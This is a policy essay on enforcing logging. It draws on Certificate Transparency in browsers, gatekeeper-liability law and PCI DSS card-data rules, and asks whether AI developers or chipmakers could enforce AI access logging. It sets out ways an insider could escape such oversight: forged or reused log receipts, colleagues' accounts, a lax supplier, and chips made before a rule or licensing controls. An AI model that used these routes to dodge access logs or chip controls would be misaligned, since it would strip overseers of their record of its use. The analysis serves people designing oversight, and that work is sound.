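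Logging also gave Google a reasonable cutoff date. The May 2017 plan spared Symantec certificates issued from June 2016, when Chrome began enforcing logging for the company, because domain owners had a fair chance of spotting false certificates issued from then on. Without the logs, Google would have had no comparable reason to trust Symantec's newer certificates more than its older ones.

Chrome now uses the logs' timestamps for the cut-off itself. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) calls this constraint SCTNotAfter. It works like this:

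1. Google sets a phase-out date for a CA's root certificate, for example September 1.
2. A website has a certificate from that CA with an SCT from August 20. Chrome goes on accepting it until it expires.
3. The website renews with the same CA, and the new certificate's SCTs are from September 10. Chrome rejects it by default.
4. Once the last certificate from before the phase-out date has expired or been revoked, Google removes the root.

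A CA writes the issue date on its own certificates and could backdate them, as WoSign did. The timestamp in an SCT is signed by the log, so a CA would need a log operator's help to backdate it.

The method spares websites most of the disruption that Symantec's customers faced. Nothing breaks on the day of the cut-off, and websites only need a different CA at their next renewal. The CA, however, loses nearly all its new business that day. Symantec was large enough to negotiate and delay for more than a year. Size protects a CA much less today, so the threat to distrust a large one is more credible.

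### The vote browser makers lost in 2019

Browser makers also used their power to settle a policy dispute in which no CA had done anything wrong. In 2019 a certificate could last up to 825 days. Google, Apple and Mozilla wanted a limit of about a year, so that new rules would reach every certificate sooner and a compromised certificate would be usable for less time. The burden would fall on website owners, who would have to replace certificates more often, and on the CAs that served them.

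The proposal went to a vote in the CA/Browser Forum, where a ballot needs two-thirds of the voting CAs and a majority of the browser makers. Among the CAs, 11 voted in favour, 20 voted against and 2 abstained, which amounted to 35% support (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Helme (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, counted 40 votes in total, so seven browser makers took part. All seven voted yes, but the ballot failed because too few CAs supported it. Helme recalled that the browser makers had been divided in an earlier vote on the subject, with Google and Mozilla in favour, Microsoft and the Chinese browser maker Qihoo 360 against, and Apple abstaining.

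The CAs that voted no had reasons beyond their own convenience. Writing for Entrust Datacard in *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) said that the ballot addressed hypothetical problems and that nobody had provided a thorough analysis of its security benefits. Three members of the Forum had also polled their customers. Of the DigiCert customers who answered, 81% opposed the ballot and 70% had no automation for replacing certificates, so shorter lifetimes would mean more manual work and more chances to forget a renewal.

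Early in 2020 Apple imposed the limit anyway, announcing at a Forum meeting in Bratislava that its devices and Safari would reject certificates issued on or after September 1 that lasted more than 398 days, according to SSL.com's *Apple Limits SSL/TLS Certificate Lifetimes to 398 Days* (2020). Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. Apple hardly needed them to, because few website owners would buy a certificate that failed on every iPhone. Its rule in effect covered all publicly trusted certificates, and Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* (2020) reported it that way.

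Apple's penalty went beyond rejecting certificates that lasted longer than its limit. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020), of the Italian company Aruba, wrote that he understood Apple would also treat issuing one as a violation of its root policy. A CA that did so would risk its place in Apple's root store, even if the customer never meant to use the certificate in Safari. He pointed out that Apple's public announcement did not say this, and asked Apple to publish it.

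When the Forum next voted on certificate lifetimes, in April 2025, it agreed to reduce them in stages to 47 days by March 2029. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) lists 25 CAs and all four participating browser makers in favour, none against, and 5 CAs abstaining. Six of the CAs that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. The first reduction took effect in March 2026.

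Some CAs may have come to support the change, since automatic renewal had become more common and CAs can sell the tools for it. But they also knew how the last dispute had ended, and a CA that expects to lose either way does better to vote yes and bargain over the schedule. So the unanimous result in 2025 is weak evidence that the CAs wanted the change.

### How far Chrome's rules reach in 2026

Google's root policy, in force since February 2026, covers much more than whether a CA logs its certificates and checks who is asking for them. Among its newer rules are these:

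| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A CA must log every precertificate before issuing the matching certificate | June 15, 2026 |
| A CA's policy documents must state that it follows Google's policy | June 15, 2026 |
| Customers must be able to get and renew every type of certificate automatically | March 15, 2027 |
| New certificates must serve only to identify websites | March 15, 2027 |
| Each CA may have at most two roots in Chrome's store | September 15, 2027 |
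| Google removes roots whose keys are more than 15 years old | In yearly steps, with exceptions |

The logging rule goes further than the 2018 rule, which penalised only the certificate. A CA that issues a certificate without first logging a precertificate now violates the root policy and must report the failure publicly as an incident. Google can respond by restricting the CA or removing its root.

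Some of these rules affect more than web browsing. Many organisations use certificates from public CAs to identify employees' devices on a company network or to connect pieces of software. Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome's Root Program Policy v1.8* advises them to move to private CAs before March 2027, because public CAs will no longer be able to issue certificates that cover both websites and these other uses. Google's reason is that a root store made for websites should not have to accommodate other uses. That is sensible, but it means a browser maker is deciding how companies run their internal networks.

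Google also supervises the CAs as businesses. A CA must tell Google at least 30 days before a sale, where the law allows it, and must not assume that the buyer will inherit Chrome's trust. Google may require the new owner to apply again. A CA also needs Google's express approval before it extends its trusted status to certain outsiders, such as a CA that isn't in Chrome's store. CAs have 14 days to answer most requests for information, and Google can order extra audits. Symantec escaped its dispute by selling to a competitor, but a CA in the same position today would need Google's cooperation to sell.

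Google includes and removes roots "at its sole discretion", according to its *Apply for Inclusion*. Its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) guarantees no CA a place and requires a root to give Chrome's users more value than risk. The policy also allows Google to limit a CA to particular domains, such as those of one country. Google's log policy gives the Chrome team sole discretion over which CT logs count. In February 2025, Google asked the CAs in its store to acknowledge Version 1.6 and their intention to follow it, and all of them did, according to Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025).

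Google's power over CAs has limits. CAs must also follow the Forum's common rules, and Google acknowledges that it can't grant exceptions to those. The policy doesn't apply to private CAs that serve a single organisation. Google also sometimes listens to objections. According to its *Moving Forward, Together*, it first proposed removing roots after 7 years, then extended this to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying how widely devices recognised the older roots. But Google decides when to give way, and the policy gives CAs no outside body to appeal to.

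### Do browser makers have a reason to misuse this power?

Serrano and colleagues collected more than 1,300 reported incidents involving CAs and studied 379 of them in detail. They criticize the CAs, which profit by selling as many certificates as possible while others bear most of the harm from a bad one. They also identify cases in which the concentration of power in the companies that run root stores was "arguably a contributing factor", and warn of conflicts of interest. Google was largely right about Symantec, but the case shows why this is a concern, because Google wrote some of the rules, investigated the breach, chose how to count the faulty certificates and decided the penalty.

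Grindal and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that browser makers have a "huge vested interest" in public confidence in the web, because people who feel safe online use it more. A bad CA's failures also hurt users of every browser. In their view, browser makers cooperate to keep certificates reliable because they all benefit, and "there are no benefits to exclusion".

Grindal and colleagues make that last claim to explain why browser makers share their lists of trusted CAs instead of keeping them secret from rivals, which is a different question from the one Serrano and colleagues raise. A company could share its list and still gain by leaving a particular CA off it. But their broader point still applies, since the fear of losing users, which made Google cautious about enforcing CT, should also deter a browser maker from dropping honest CAs without good reason. That fear makes browser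 makers hesitate to distrust a large CA, as the long negotiations over Symantec show. It protects a small CA much less, because few users would notice if it were dropped. Google's old promise to ignore collateral damage was never very believable for a CA with 30% of the market, but Google could easily carry it out against a CA with 0.1%.

The restraint is also weaker when the browser maker has other businesses to protect. Google makes the dominant browser, Chrome, and runs the root store it relies on. It also operates CT logs and decides which logs Chrome accepts. Since 2017 it has had its own root CA, Google Trust Services, which issues certificates to outside customers as well as to Google. It therefore competes with companies whose access to the market it controls. A rule such as compulsory automation is easy to meet for a CA that automated everything from the start, but harder for an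 older CA with many customers who renew by hand.

The conflict already existed in 2017. Google and Apple both ran subordinate CAs under one of Symantec's roots, and by that April they were the only outside companies still in that programme, according to Mozilla. One participant in the public discussion asked whether Google's own certificates would lose trust along with everyone else's. The final plan exempted independently run and audited subordinate CAs that Symantec had already disclosed to Google, a description that fits Google's and Apple's. The exemption was reasonable because Symantec's staff did not control those CAs, so Symantec's failures were little evidence of how well they were run. But Google, which wrote the exemption, and Apple appear to have gained the most from it, and both make browsers.

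None of this shows that Google has used its veto to help its own CA. It told Symantec's customers that they could move to any trusted CA, and the business went to DigiCert. Mozilla, which sells no certificates, reached similar conclusions about Symantec from its own investigation. Google's interests have mostly matched those of Chrome's users so far, so it is hard to tell which Google was following. If Google could gain by removing a CA that had done little wrong, the only safeguards would be publicity and the judgement of other browser makers.

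### The European Union's answer

The European Union has limited browser makers' power over some CAs. Article 45 of its revised regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, requires browser makers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from CAs that a member state supervises. Browsers must also display the website owner's identity as recorded in the certificate.

Browser makers, including Mozilla and Google, objected while the law was being negotiated, and in November 2023 hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against it. They feared that a government could have a CA it supervised issue false certificates to intercept people's traffic, and that the law would forbid browser makers from removing that CA. The law also bars mandatory requirements beyond its own for the certificates it covers. Critics worried that this would prevent browsers from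 requiring Certificate Transparency, the best available way to catch such abuse.

The final text, in force since May 2024, keeps the duty, except that a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach may take precautionary measures against particular certificates. It must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor, which investigates and can ask the browser maker to end the measures if it finds that the certificate should remain qualified. The law therefore gives CAs a public authority that can review the browser maker's decision, which Chrome's policy doesn't. But the supervisor may belong to the same government that wanted the false certificate, which weakens this protection.

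According to a recital, which explains the law but does not create duties, browser makers also remain free to secure connections as they think best. One way to reconcile this with Article 45 is for a website to use two certificates. An ordinary one secures the connection and has to meet the browser's rules, including logging, while the qualified one only supplies the owner's name. Browser makers could then still refuse connections, but they could not refuse to display the owner's identity. If regulators or courts instead decide that a qualified certificate must be enough to secure a connection by itself, browsers might have to accept certificates that are not in any public log.

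## What does a company need in order to enforce logging on others?

Google could make CAs log their certificates because few people would buy a certificate that Chrome rejected. A company that wanted to enforce AI access logging would need similar power over the people using the models. Lawyers have studied a version of this problem for decades, usually asking when a go-between such as an accountant or lawyer can stop someone else's misconduct.

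### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called these go-betweens gatekeepers. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit the misconduct but could have disrupted it by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts may stop a company from using them to sell shares.

Kraakman proposed four conditions for imposing this duty, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. In paraphrase, they are:

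1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have little or no private incentive to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper's checks can sour its dealings with honest customers.

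Ordinary penalties probably can't deter the worst misuse of privileged access. An executive who leaves no record has little reason to fear prosecution, and if he is using the model to seize power, he may expect to control the prosecutors. It is harder to predict whether companies will have their own incentives to enforce logging. Google had its own reasons for wanting certificates logged, so no law had to compel it. A company that would lose money by enforcing AI access logging might need legal pressure, and Kraakman's conditions mainly help decide when that pressure is worthwhile.

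*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that making companies liable for failing to stop others' wrongdoing is very hard to justify. Supporters must show that adding this liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the individuals and companies responsible, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. This is a serious objection to a law that would make, for example, cloud hosts liable for their customers' unlogged use. It has less force against a company that enforces logging voluntarily, as Google did.

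Kraakman distinguished several jobs a gatekeeper might do. A "bouncer" turns away people who fail a simple test. A "chaperone", such as a company's regular law firm, knows its client well enough to notice and discourage subtler wrongdoing. A "whistleblower" reports what it finds to the authorities. Chrome acts as a bouncer, since it checks for valid signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) without judging whether the certificate was properly issued. An enforcer of AI access logging could also be a bouncer, checking only that access was logged and leaving auditors to judge whether the logged purpose was acceptable. This is much easier than deciding which uses of a model are dangerous.

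### Six conditions

Kraakman's conditions leave out some advantages that Chrome had from the start, such as running on the user's own device. Together, his account and the history of CT suggest six conditions for a company to enforce logging:

1. **It stands where the use happens.** Chrome is running when the user connects to a website, so it sees the certificate at the moment it matters.
2. **It can check cheaply for a log entry.** Chrome verifies a few signatures in about a millisecond.
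3. **It can refuse.** Chrome can block the connection, and no law has clearly forbidden this, although Europe's eIDAS regulation might restrict it for some certificates.
4. **Refusing costs it little.** Google risked losing users to other browsers, and reduced the risk by introducing the rule in stages.
5. **Those it polices have no exit.** An exit is a supplier or route through which someone can avoid the enforcer. A CA had no other way to reach Chrome's users.
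6. **It is not itself the party being logged.** Chrome mostly polices certificates from companies that Google doesn't own.

#### Checking for an entry

In an AI version of the SCT, the developer might send an entry to an outside log before a session starts, giving the user's identity, the model, the user's privileges and the stated purpose. The log would return a signed receipt. The enforcer would verify the signature and allow the session only if the receipt is valid.

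Verifying the signature would be as easy as it is for Chrome. Checking that the receipt belongs to the session would be harder. An SCT covers the certificate itself, which the browser has, so the browser can confirm that the two match. A receipt for an AI session covers only a description of the session, which may be false. Someone could log a session with the public model and then run the version without safeguards, or use one receipt for a hundred sessions. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to observe at least which model is running, for whom and when. A company might therefore be able to refuse service easily but have no good way of knowing when it should.

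#### The cost of refusing

Refusal did Google little harm partly because a small number of CAs could make most of the changes that CT required on behalf of websites. Stark and colleagues count this among the main reasons for CT's low error rate. An AI enforcer with a few very large customers would be in a worse position, because refusing just one could cost it a large part of its revenue.

The law can also unintentionally discourage enforcement. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages that subscribers posted on online services. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe because it wrongly believed that the company couldn't screen messages before they were posted. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, with greater responsibility for what its users posted, because the company did screen messages. A company reading both decisions could conclude that it was safer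 not to screen. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

Companies face a similar problem when monitoring their own employees. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of research on company liability, explains that a company may monitor its staff less if the evidence it finds can be used against it. One remedy is to penalise the company for failing to take reasonable monitoring steps, instead of for every offence its staff commit. For AI, this suggests penalising an enforcer for letting an unlogged session through, but not for allowing a properly logged session that later turns out to be harmful. Penalising the enforcer for the logged session would give it a reason to keep poor records.

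#### Policing oneself

Kraakman's four conditions assume that the gatekeeper is a third party, not the wrongdoer. This is often false for AI, because the developer runs the model, keeps the log and employs the executive whose use most needs logging.

Making the company liable may not solve this. Kraakman's survey describes Arlen and Carney's argument that such liability does little to deter fraud by top managers acting for their own benefit, especially if the company is close to bankruptcy and they are trying to save their jobs. The managers who would have to enforce the rule are breaking it themselves, while the company pays the penalty.

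Google has a mild form of this conflict, since it runs its own CA and Chrome has to check that CA's certificates. But Safari and Firefox check them too, so if Chrome quietly accepted unlogged certificates from Google, they would still fail for Safari and Firefox users. No outside company does a similar check on a developer's internal model.

### Needing every browser or just one supplier

Google's leverage over CAs came from its market share, but market share would give a company much less leverage over someone who wants to hide misuse of an AI model. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference.

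Suppose a CA sells certificates worth V a year and would lose a share s of those sales if it didn't log. Logging costs c a year, so the CA is better off logging whenever sV is greater than c. If s is 0.6, roughly Chrome's market share in 2018, and c is 1% of V, refusing to log costs the CA 0.6V a year, 60 times as much as logging. Even if half of Chrome's users click through the warning and the loss falls to 0.3V, refusing still costs 30 times as much.

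The real loss could well be larger, because a website owner wants a certificate that works for nearly all visitors. One that fails for 60% of them is worth much less than 40% of the normal price. But the formula also makes small browsers look too powerful. It gives a browser with 2% of users enough leverage, since 0.02V is more than 0.01V, but many of those users would probably switch browsers when websites stopped working. Chrome's size helped partly because websites couldn't realistically tell most of their visitors to use another browser.

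This pressure worked on CAs, whose business depends on their certificates being widely accepted. It didn't constrain attackers in the same way, because someone with an unlogged false certificate could still have used it against Firefox users until Firefox began enforcing CT in 2025.

A person hiding misuse of an AI model needs only one supplier that will serve him without enforcing the logging rule, unlike a seller, who needs wide acceptance. If there are five suppliers, and each independently has a 90% chance of enforcing the rule, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. He therefore has about a 41% chance of finding one that doesn't. The table shows how the chance that every supplier enforces the rule changes with the number of suppliers and their reliability.

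| Number of suppliers | Each enforces with probability 0.9 | Each enforces with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

Market share is not part of this calculation. Even if four strict suppliers held 98% of the market, the misuser would go to the fifth if that supplier had a capable enough model or enough computing power.

In practice, the suppliers' decisions would not be independent. If all five followed the same law and used the same auditors, they might hold or fail together, and the chance that all of them held could be as high as 90%. If their failures never coincided, the chance would be only 50%. Competition moves the chance towards 50%, because a supplier gains most from relaxing its rules when all the others are strict and the customers they reject need another supplier.

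The calculation also leaves out the risk of getting caught on each attempt to find the lax supplier. That risk is greater if suppliers report the people they turn away, so a few reliable suppliers that share information about refusals could be more effective than the table indicates.

In his 1998 survey, Kraakman wrote that gatekeepers' success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily people can "contract around honest gatekeepers". Zittrain's history includes a case in which a wrongdoer hardly needed a gatekeeper. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing software people used to copy music and films. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because the newest file-sharing networks often had no central service that anyone could shut down. Similarly, someone with a copy of a model's weights and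 enough hardware to run it could do without a developer's service or a cloud host.

An enforcer may be able to recover some of Google's leverage by policing companies instead of individual users. An AI developer with many customers has a lot of revenue to lose, so it may agree to log everything to keep selling. But it could log its customers' sessions and leave out its chief executive's, unless the enforcer can see those too.

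### How card networks make companies log

Payment-card networks such as Visa and Mastercard already require other companies to keep logs. A shop that can't take the main cards loses a large share of its sales, so the networks can set conditions on how companies handle card data. One condition is that a company must log what its own staff do with the data.

The rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* describes the 2024 version as still current in mid-2026. The council writes the standard but does not enforce it. The card networks and the banks that handle shops' card payments decide which companies must comply and which must prove that they do.

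Requirement 10 of the standard covers logging and is quite close to what an AI access log would need. It applies to employees, contractors and outside suppliers, but not to cardholders using their own cards. A company must log every person's access to card data and everything its administrators do. Each entry must record the user, the type of event, the date and time, the event's origin, whether it succeeded, and which data or system it affected. An AI access log would also need to record the purpose of the access, which Requirement 10 does not list.

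The company must also log access to the logs and every time someone starts, stops or pauses logging. According to the standard, malicious users often turn off logging before doing anything else. A similar rule might have drawn attention to the setting that switched off Anthropic's log of flagged traffic for eleven months, but only if someone had read the entry and understood it.

The main weakness is that the company keeps the logs. The standard requires the company to protect the logs from changes and promptly copy them to a central internal server or another medium that is hard to alter, but doesn't require it to send them to an outside log or publish a Merkle root. An assessor interviews administrators and examines the company's system configurations and log data. The card network doesn't check for a log entry each time an employee opens a customer's record, and can't block the employee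 if the entry is missing.

Combining contracts with inspections is common in other industries. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators require companies to reserve the right to inspect their business partners and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. This approach suits cases where nobody can put a machine check at the point of use, but enforcement then depends on how well and how often someone inspects.

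### How well companies comply

The available evidence suggests that many companies let their controls lapse. The best-known figures come from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security assessments and compliance advice. It collects reports from the interim assessments that companies undergo some months before their annual ones.

In 2016, 55.4% of the companies in Verizon's data complied fully with PCI DSS, the highest share recorded up to then, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. By 2019 the share had fallen to 27.9%. American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* says the 2019 figure is based on 334 assessment reports from 60 countries, and that the rate was 36.7% the previous year.

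These figures make compliance with the logging rule look worse than it was, because a company counts as failing if it misses any part of the standard. The version in force from 2019 to March 2024 had 252 detailed requirements, only some of which concerned logs. But Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) lists Requirement 10, which covers logging, among the three requirements that companies had the most difficulty meeting throughout that period, measured by the share of controls missing. In 2023, 15.4% of the companies assessed did not meet the rule to keep their logs for at least a year, with the latest three months ready for analysis.

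Verizon warns that its sample may not represent companies in general. The 2023 sample was also small, at about 65 assessments judging by the published percentages. Any bias could go either way, because companies that pay for an extra assessment may be unusually careful or may already know they have a problem.

Verizon also found that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed theft of card data had Requirement 10 in place at the time, eWeek reported in 2018. This suggests that logs are often inadequate in the cases where an investigator most needs them. It doesn't show that better logging would have prevented the thefts, because a company with bad logs probably has other weaknesses, and investigators look harder for missing controls after a theft than an assessor does in an ordinary year.

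Chrome's 99.5% compliance soon after the 2018 rule took effect was much higher. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Chrome's counts connections instead of companies and CT requires far less than PCI DSS. Still, companies had trouble even with individual requirements of the card standard. In 2023, 90.5% of those assessed fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit, the best result for any of the twelve main requirements, while 52.4% met the one on secure software, the second worst.

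Part of the reason is probably the timing of the checks. Chrome tests for SCTs at every new connection, so a CA that stops logging soon gets complaints from its customers. Verizon found that some companies pay attention to their controls only as the annual assessment approaches. This will leave accidental gaps in an honest company's logs, but an executive who wants to use an AI model without a record could also create a gap deliberately, since he would know roughly when the assessor was coming. An enforcer that relied on inspections could make this harder by requiring the developer to send entries to an outside log as they were created, so that an unexplained gap would be visible within hours. A single session missing from an otherwise busy log would still be easy to overlook.

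## Could chipmakers enforce AI access logging?

Frontier models run on specialised chips that only a few companies can design and even fewer can make. A developer that lost its supply would soon fall behind, so a chipmaker could demand a lot as a condition of sale. But a chipmaker can withhold chips only before it sells them, and an executive with a private copy of a model could use them for years afterwards in a data centre the chipmaker doesn't run.

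### How concentrated is the supply?

Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller of AI chips. AMD is its main American rival, and Huawei sells mostly within China. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips for their own data centres, usually with a specialist partner. The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned primer, puts Broadcom's share of this custom work at about 70% and Marvell's at about 25%, though these are rough figures.

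Google's chips are now a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) it designs itself. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, twice the previous quarter's total. In the spring, Broadcom was also planning to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026). A frontier developer that disliked Nvidia's conditions could therefore try another supplier.

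The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If Nvidia refused to supply one of them, it could lose a large part of its sales.

Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Outside China, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A developer that switched from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs would still depend on both companies.

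However, TSMC and ASML are even further from the use of a model than Nvidia is. ASML sells machines that TSMC uses for many years to make chips for many designers. The designers sell the chips to server makers and cloud companies, which rent them to developers, whose staff use the models. If ASML cut off TSMC because one developer's chief executive had used a model without logging it, almost everyone in the industry would be harmed, but the executive would still have his chips.

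### What refusing a sale can do

In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer it had doubts about. American lawmakers suspect that some of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips went to China in breach of US export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had raised concerns. He said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of its equipment, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

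Nvidia could refuse Megaspeed's next order, but that did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. Nvidia also noticed a problem only after people visited data centres, and the visits left it unsure what had happened. Huang told senators he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, but conceded that others were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into the country.

Two days earlier, Huang could not tell two House committees how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, what checks it made or why it stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote this summary while investigating the company, so it may not be balanced, and a chief executive's memory is a poor guide to his company's records. Still, Nvidia was only checking whether Megaspeed's chips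 were where they should be, which is fairly simple. It would be much harder to establish by inspection whether the people using those chips had logged every session.

Refusing sales would put more pressure on a company that needs new chips every year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total AI computing power grows at that rate, a developer that can't buy more chips will see its share fall to 40% of its former level after a year. A threat to withhold the next generation of chips could persuade such a company to accept logging as a condition of sale, but it would not worry an insider who needs only a few of the chips his company already owns.

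### The chips already in use

If a government or a group of chipmakers required every new AI chip to have a control that blocks unlogged use, anyone who wanted to avoid logging could still use chips made before the rule, which would lack the control.

In the table, the world's stock of AI computing power is 100 on the day the rule begins. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, the total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year. After *t* years it is 100 × 2.5ᵗ, and chips from before the rule make up 1/2.5ᵗ of it. The last column shows their share if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year.

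| Years after the rule | Total stock | Stock without the control | Share without the control | Share if growth is 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 100 | 6% | 30% |

The share of computing power outside the rule falls quickly, but the amount stays the same. After two years it still equals the world's entire stock on the day the rule began, which was enough to run every frontier model that existed then. A small group misusing one model might need a thousandth of that or less.

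The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because owners retire old chips, which break down and use more electricity for the same work, and because newer chips are better suited to running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing that fast, chips from before the rule would provide about 22% of it after one year and 5% after two. A future frontier model might run slowly and expensively on them. This matters to a company serving millions of customers, but much less to a few people who want private answers. Those people would also have a reason to keep old chips that others were throwing away.

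Chrome's similar loophole for older certificates closed as they expired. Chips don't expire, unless somebody designs them to.

### Could a chip enforce logging after delivery?

Some researchers have proposed designing chips in roughly this way. They call it on-chip governance, and the 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security, is a well-known case for it. One version is an operating licence that has to be renewed. Applied to access logs, it might work like this:

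1. A data-centre chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which lasts 30 days.
2. Before the licence runs out, the data centre's operator shows the licensing body that it has been sending entries to an outside access log.
3. The licensing body signs a new licence, and the chip verifies the signature.
4. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

A licence would let chipmakers keep their leverage after a sale. It could also build on existing technology, since many commercial chips already have the security features needed to check a signature and refuse unapproved software.

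The harder problem is deciding when to renew. The licensing body could confirm that a log exists and that nobody has altered it, but not that the executive's session is in it. The chip can't confirm this either, because it performs arithmetic, often for many users' requests at once, and nothing in the arithmetic identifies a person or shows what authority they have. The developer's software handles names, privileges and stated purposes before the work reaches the chip.

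A more ambitious design would have the chip report which software it is running, and the licensing body would approve only software that logs every session. This would make logging much harder to switch off. But the developer's software changes constantly, and somebody would have to confirm that each new version had no way around the log. An insider could also log in with a colleague's account or give a false purpose, and the chip would run as usual.

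So a chip could help enforce logging if someone else first made sure that the developer's software identified its users honestly. Without that check, the chip would mostly just ensure that a log exists.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has publicly rejected any control that lets someone else turn off its chips. In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, PC Gamer reports. The regulator was concerned about "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. About a week later, Nvidia published a reply in English and Chinese.

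Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's chips, graphics processing units (GPUs), "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Nvidia also addressed the statement to American policymakers who were considering such controls. It pointed out that hospitals, air-traffic control and self-driving cars use its chips, and said that built-in controls would be a gift to hackers.

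Part of this objection doesn't apply to an operating licence for logging. Nvidia was criticising switches that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", but a licensing rule could be public, so buyers would know about it. The rule could also cover only large data centres, which would exempt hospital scanners.

The rest of the objection is strong. Someone who stole the key that signs licences could approve unlogged use anywhere. An attacker who took the licensing body offline for a month could stop much of the world's AI computing. When a browser makes a mistake enforcing Certificate Transparency, it usually shows a warning that many users can click past, but a chip that wrongly stops takes down everything running on it. Several parties could share control of the licences, but any design that reliably stops dishonest users will also sometimes stop honest users.

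Enforcement could also hurt chipmakers' sales. China questioned Nvidia over only a suspicion of hidden controls, and a chip that an American company could openly disable would be harder to sell there. Buyers in other countries might also prefer a chip that the US government can't turn off, even if it is slower.

The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* makes the opposite argument about location checks. Without them, it says, American officials have to choose between broad export restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which let smugglers divert more chips to China. It argues that officials could safely approve more sales if they could verify where chips were. This is a good argument for location checks, because a buyer who accepts them may get chips that officials would otherwise have refused. It is harder to apply to access logging, because most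 buyers can already get chips without logging anything. A logging licence would offer them nothing in return unless governments first made it a condition of export.

### What Congress is considering

The main American bill on chip controls began with a stronger proposal. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted rules to track exported chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May with Foster as a cosponsor, would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted but not a way to disable them. It says that nobody may interpret it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause would leave chipmakers free to add kill switches voluntarily, so the Center for AI Safety overstates it by describing it as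 explicitly forbidding them.

A company would have several ways to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists them:

- periodic audits at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips
- location checks by "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply
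- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department accepts

The ping works because signals can't travel faster than light. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within about 1,500 kilometres. The ping doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

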